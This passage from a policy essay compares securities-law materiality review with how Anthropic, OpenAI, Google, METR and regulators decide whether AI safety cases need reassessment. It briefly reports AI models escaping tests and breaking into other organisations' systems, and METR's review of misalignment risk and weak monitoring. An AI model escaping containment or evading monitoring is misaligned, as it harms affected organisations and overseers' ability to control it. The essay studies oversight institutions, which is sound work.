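Managers and their lawyers first decide whether her three successes matter enough to mention. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, so they have a reason to ask. An outside auditor then checks the accounts and can refuse to approve them if it considers them materially wrong, though it would probably have little to say about a filter unless the failure threatened a large contract.

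SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. They can write to a company to ask why it left something out, as they did with AT&T's report of stolen phone records. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies. If the staff suspect a violation, the agency's enforcement lawyers can compel documents and testimony, and the SEC can then sue.

Investors can sue without the SEC's permission, usually on behalf of everyone who bought the shares in the same period. The judge assumes that the complaint is accurate and decides whether a reasonable investor could have considered the fact important. If the case goes to trial, a jury decides whether the fact was material. An appeals court can correct the judge's legal errors.

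The later stages influence the earlier ones because outsiders can obtain the evidence. Once a suit passes its first test, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In the biology case, discovery would turn up the engineers' emails. Damages give investors a reason to sue, and their lawyers usually work for a share of the money recovered, so a person who lost $300 can take part in a suit that costs millions. Judges also publish their reasons, so a company lawyer deciding what to do about a handful of injury reports can read the Supreme Court's reasoning about the Zicam reports.

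In 1995, Congress made it harder for investors to sue. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, they must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and allege facts that strongly suggest the company acted deliberately or recklessly. They normally can't get the company's documents through discovery until a judge has ruled that the complaint is sufficient, so they rely on former employees, journalists and leaks to learn what happened inside the company. If the researcher had accepted a payment from the developer and promised to keep her findings confidential, investors might never hear of her.

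Settlements remove most of the remaining chances for a ruling. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, has found that fewer than 1 per cent reach trial. Judges dismiss roughly half, and companies settle nearly all the others. Halliburton's shareholders sued in 2002, and their case went to the Supreme Court twice. The company settled for $100 million in 2016, so no jury decided whether its statements were material. Lawyers negotiate such settlements by guessing what a jury would do, so juries still influence many cases that settle.

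### Judges' rules of thumb

Because so few cases reach a jury, judges make most rulings on materiality, often at the stage where they are supposed to leave close questions open. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Mitu Gulati argued in *How Do Judges Maximize?* (2002) that judges in securities cases rely on rules of thumb. A busy judge with no training in finance gains little from spending weeks on a complicated fraud claim. By applying a rule that investors ignore vague optimism or small percentages, the judge can reject the claim in a paragraph. Other judges then cite the ruling, and the rule of thumb becomes law although nobody has checked whether investors really ignore such things.

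*Fraud by Hindsight* (2004), by Gulati, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Donald Langevoort, found a similar pattern. Judges who warned against hindsight were mostly explaining why they had dismissed a complaint early, and were seldom trying to correct for bias in how people weigh evidence after a bad outcome.

Such research depends on written opinions, which are a skewed sample. A judge who lets a suit continue may write very little, and a settled case may leave no opinion. Many opinions also give several grounds for dismissal, such as immateriality and lack of intent, so a count of dismissals would not show how often materiality decided the case. A dismissal that relies on a shortcut may still be correct, since some of these suits are weak.

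Safety staff who review 200 reports a year will also invent shortcuts, perhaps ignoring anonymous reports or any attack that works less than 5 per cent of the time. Judges at least publish their shortcuts, so professors could criticise them.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has most of the power to interpret the policy. The officer shares the final decision on each risk assessment with the chief executive and is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If staff disagreed about whether a new model was "significantly" more capable than earlier ones, the officer would settle it. The officer also approves releases, so the person who interprets the rules helps make the decisions they are meant to restrain.

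Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. The board hears about all these reports every quarter. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that the officer considered a report without assessing whether the officer was right to dismiss it.

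The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

OpenAI does not specify who would decide whether new evidence has materially undermined the case for a particular model; it says only "we". An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on the original justification, so it would probably advise on reopening it as well. OpenAI is more specific about changes to its governance framework. Its legal department determines which changes are needed, and material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU Code.

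At Google, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reviews material updates to a safety case. The framework doesn't identify the body's members, so a reader cannot tell whether a safety researcher, a lawyer or the head of a product team makes the final decision. Google also decides what to tell governments. It aims to share information with them if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

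The developer normally decides first, because its staff have the evidence and can act on it the same day. A listed company's managers also decide first, but they expect an auditor to examine the accounts within months and know that a court may examine their decision within years, which probably makes them more careful.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

For AI risk, the closest thing to a second decider is an outside reviewer the developer has invited. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting several times in 2026, and the two have disagreed in public.

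In the spring, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original and explained how the two differed. METR had no power to order anything, but its objection led Anthropic to revise its reasoning.

The October review covered the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought this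 was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Both sides concluded that the risk was low, but their disagreement about why matters for a reassessment trigger because it affects which new facts each side would consider material. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, a more capable model immediately undermines that conclusion. If it is low because alignment training works, a more capable model may change little, while evidence that the training fails would be decisive.

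Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to say whether any of its redactions are material to their disagreements with the company. In the October review, examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could warn readers that the public report alone was too reassuring, while keeping the examples confidential.

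The clause worked less well in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content.

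Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers who learn that the redacted evidence was material still have to choose whom to believe, because they cannot see it.

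METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated research. METR suggested that describing the acceleration as roughly twofold would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording in August. Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member, went further after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have "already been crossed", according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

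On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, since it requires only that the company "observe or expect" a doubling. METR's criticism may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic's forecasts may have changed for other reasons. Nobody with authority ruled on whether the August wording had been fair.

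The announcement could require outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report, but only once Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, so the company still controls when the duty starts.

### How independent a reviewer can be

Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

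The reviews published since then are some evidence against the first complaint, because METR reached conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

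Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so some dependence does not disqualify a reviewer. But the law requires a listed company to have an auditor, and a public body inspects the auditors' work. Anthropic could probably replace METR with a friendlier reviewer more easily than it could stop having its accounts audited.

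### What public authorities can do

Regulators can demand evidence that METR has to ask for. Their powers to make a developer reassess a model are less direct.

| Authority | Access to evidence | Nearest power to force a reassessment | Penalties | Private suits under the same law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, information and its own tests of the model | Require protections, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
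| California's Attorney General | Subpoenas, court discovery and incident reports to the state | Penalise a developer that breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Only by employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| New York's Attorney General and Department of Financial Services (from 2027) | Subpoenas, incident reports and disclosure statements | Penalise a developer that breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |
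| FTC | Demands for documents and testimony | Order a company to run a safety programme that outsiders check | Usually none for a first violation, but more than $50,000 for each breach of an order | None |

The AI Office has the best access to evidence. If a provider's documents do not show whether it is complying, the Office can test the model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for the source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk.

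The AI Act's list of measures, however, oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The Commission could still fine a provider that wrongly refused to reassess a model, because the power to fine is not limited in this way. But it would have to threaten a fine or start its own tests, which would be slower than ordering the provider to reassess.

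A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On a complex technical question, such as whether a safety justification still holds, they usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error. They also check that its facts are accurate and that it gave adequate reasons. Members of the public who think the Commission was too lenient can rarely bring a case, because they must show that its decision concerns them directly and individually.

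The first real case may come soon. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats this as the Act's first enforcement test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

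The Commission may never rule on materiality. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act. If they are wrong, the Commission might have to decide whether the escapes "materially undermined" a justification that assumed the tests were sealed, and its reasons would be the first official guidance on that phrase. But it can also close the case by accepting a provider's commitments and making them binding, which might leave the phrase as vague as before.

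In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties. A developer may redact its published documents but must keep the full versions for five years, so they remain available if demanded later. Incident reports go to the state's emergency office, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The penalties are small for a large company. In the invented example used earlier, a full reassessment cost $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that cared only about money might prefer to risk the penalty, although bad publicity and repeated violations could cost it more.

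In 2028 Illinois will begin annual independent audits, a step the other states lack. An auditor could review the reports that the biology developer dismissed, even if nobody had complained about them. Accounting firms may be tempted to use a percentage threshold, and they will depend on the developer for their fees.

Under consumer protection law, the FTC can act if a company's safety claims deceived consumers or its practices unfairly harmed them. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. In data-security cases, the FTC has often settled for a twenty-year order that requires an outside assessor to check the company's safeguards every two years. Such an order would come closer to compelling regular reassessment than anything in the state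 laws. Breaking one can be expensive, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy.

### What happens to a dismissed report

If the biology developer dismisses the researcher's report, very few people can do anything about it. The researcher can publish her result but cannot appeal. The engineer who disagreed can report a breach of policy, if there was one. A company that builds products on the model can complain to the AI Office about a breach of the Act, if it learns of the problem. People who might catch a disease have no role before they are harmed. In securities law, investors who were misled can sue, and lawyers have a financial reason to find them.

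Regulators may not hear of the report either, because a decision not to reassess creates no document that anyone has to file. They would learn of a serious incident, but by then a reassessment would be too late to prevent it.

Even when an official questions a decision, other developers may learn nothing from the answer. The AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, and it has no equivalent of the SEC's routine publication of its letters. American judges took decades to work out when merger talks or side effects become material, and they could do so only because they could read each other's opinions. If regulators settle AI cases in private letters, every developer will have to interpret "material" without earlier decisions as a guide.

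Some secrecy is necessary, since the researcher's exact phrasing would help an attacker. A developer can usually give the reasons for a decision without revealing such details. For example, it could disclose that its filter failed in 6 per cent of attempts when its justification had assumed 1 per cent. Commercial secrets are harder to separate from the reasons, as METR found in November. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would show the evidence to elected officials, but they would have no particular expertise in judging whether a threshold had been crossed.

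### Rulings in advance

A company that is unsure whether a plan would break securities law can describe it to the SEC's staff and ask for a no-action letter. If the staff are satisfied, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement. The letter does not bind a court or stop investors from suing, but the SEC publishes it, and other companies use it as a guide.

The AI Office could also publish answers to recurring questions. A developer might ask whether a near miss at a competitor with a different filter supplier counts as grounds for an update under Measure 7.6. After fifty such answers, safety staff would have a fair idea of what the Office considers material.

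Letters would be less useful for a new finding, because the Office might need weeks to reply. They would also depend on the company's own description of the facts, and answering requests would take significant staff time. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop answering most requests about shareholder proposals for the coming season, partly because of limited resources.

### Published reasons and expert panels

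Developers could instead publish their reasons for not reassessing. Each quarter, the biology developer might list the serious reports it had dismissed, the premise each one affected, and a brief explanation. This would help outsiders see patterns, such as a company that always blames the tester. But it would also give attackers hints and give plaintiffs statements to quote in court, so lawyers would soon reduce the explanations to boilerplate. It would be better for developers to send their full reasons to the regulator immediately and publish a summary after fixing the weakness.

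An expert panel could decide disputes quickly. Britain's Takeover Panel, whose members come mostly from finance and business, rules on disputes about takeover bids while the bids are still going on. Losing parties can go to an appeal board. The courts can also review the Panel's rulings, but in the 1987 *Datafin* case the judges decided they would normally let a ruling stand during a bid and give guidance for future cases. A similar panel could read the researcher's report and the safety justification, hear both engineers, and decide within a week whether the developer must reassess.

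The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk. The panel can prompt an investigation but cannot decide a dispute. Giving such a panel the power to rule would be worthwhile, though Gyges's complaint would still apply. Few people understand these models, and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends who work there. A panel could reduce this problem by drawing three members at random from a larger list and excluding anyone with ties to the company involved.

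### How much to defer to the developer

An outside reviewer must either ask whether the developer's decision about materiality was reasonable or decide materiality afresh. American courts usually defer to directors' honest and informed business decisions, because judges know less than directors about running a company and because directors who fear being second-guessed may become too cautious. California's exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith gives developers some of the same protection.

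Deference has similar advantages for safety decisions. The staff who dismissed the report know the model better than a panel does, and they may write franker records if honest mistakes will not be held against them. But courts normally withdraw this deference when directors have a personal stake in the outcome, and an executive deciding whether to reopen the case for a profitable model may well have such a stake.

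A reviewer should decide for itself, without deferring to the developer, whether new information calls for a reassessment, because a needless reassessment usually does far less damage than a missed one. Once the developer has done a reassessment properly, with independent people involved, the reviewer has better reason to defer to the result. The developer should not be punished for a decision that was reasonable at the time, even if the reviewer disagrees with it, because the aim is to get the reassessment done.

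### Shareholder suits as a side route

When a developer sells shares to the public, its investors can bring a kind of lawsuit that nobody else can. If the biology developer had misled its investors about its filter, and the share price fell when the truth came out, they could sue for damages. If the judge allowed the suit to proceed, discovery might reveal the dismissed report and the engineers' argument about it. Regulators and the public could then learn of a decision that the company had never meant to explain.

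That could be useful, but it would be a by-product. The court would decide whether investors had been misled about something important to them, not whether the safety justification still held. If the investors won, they would receive money, but no one would have to retest the filter. Only people who bought or sold the shares can bring such a suit under Rule 10b-5. California's law does not count a fall in share value as property damage in its definition of a catastrophe. Some of these disputes may also move from public courts to arbitration, because the SEC announced in September 2025 that it would not delay a share offering merely because the company requires investors to arbitrate.

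Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research, which was more confident than its private report, shows how much investors' questions can differ from safety researchers'. If the shares had been trading then, an investor might have seen faster research as good news and paid more for them. Investors who sold too cheaply would have been the ones with a complaint, while a safety researcher would have wanted to know whether the company's protections were ready for models that improve at that speed.
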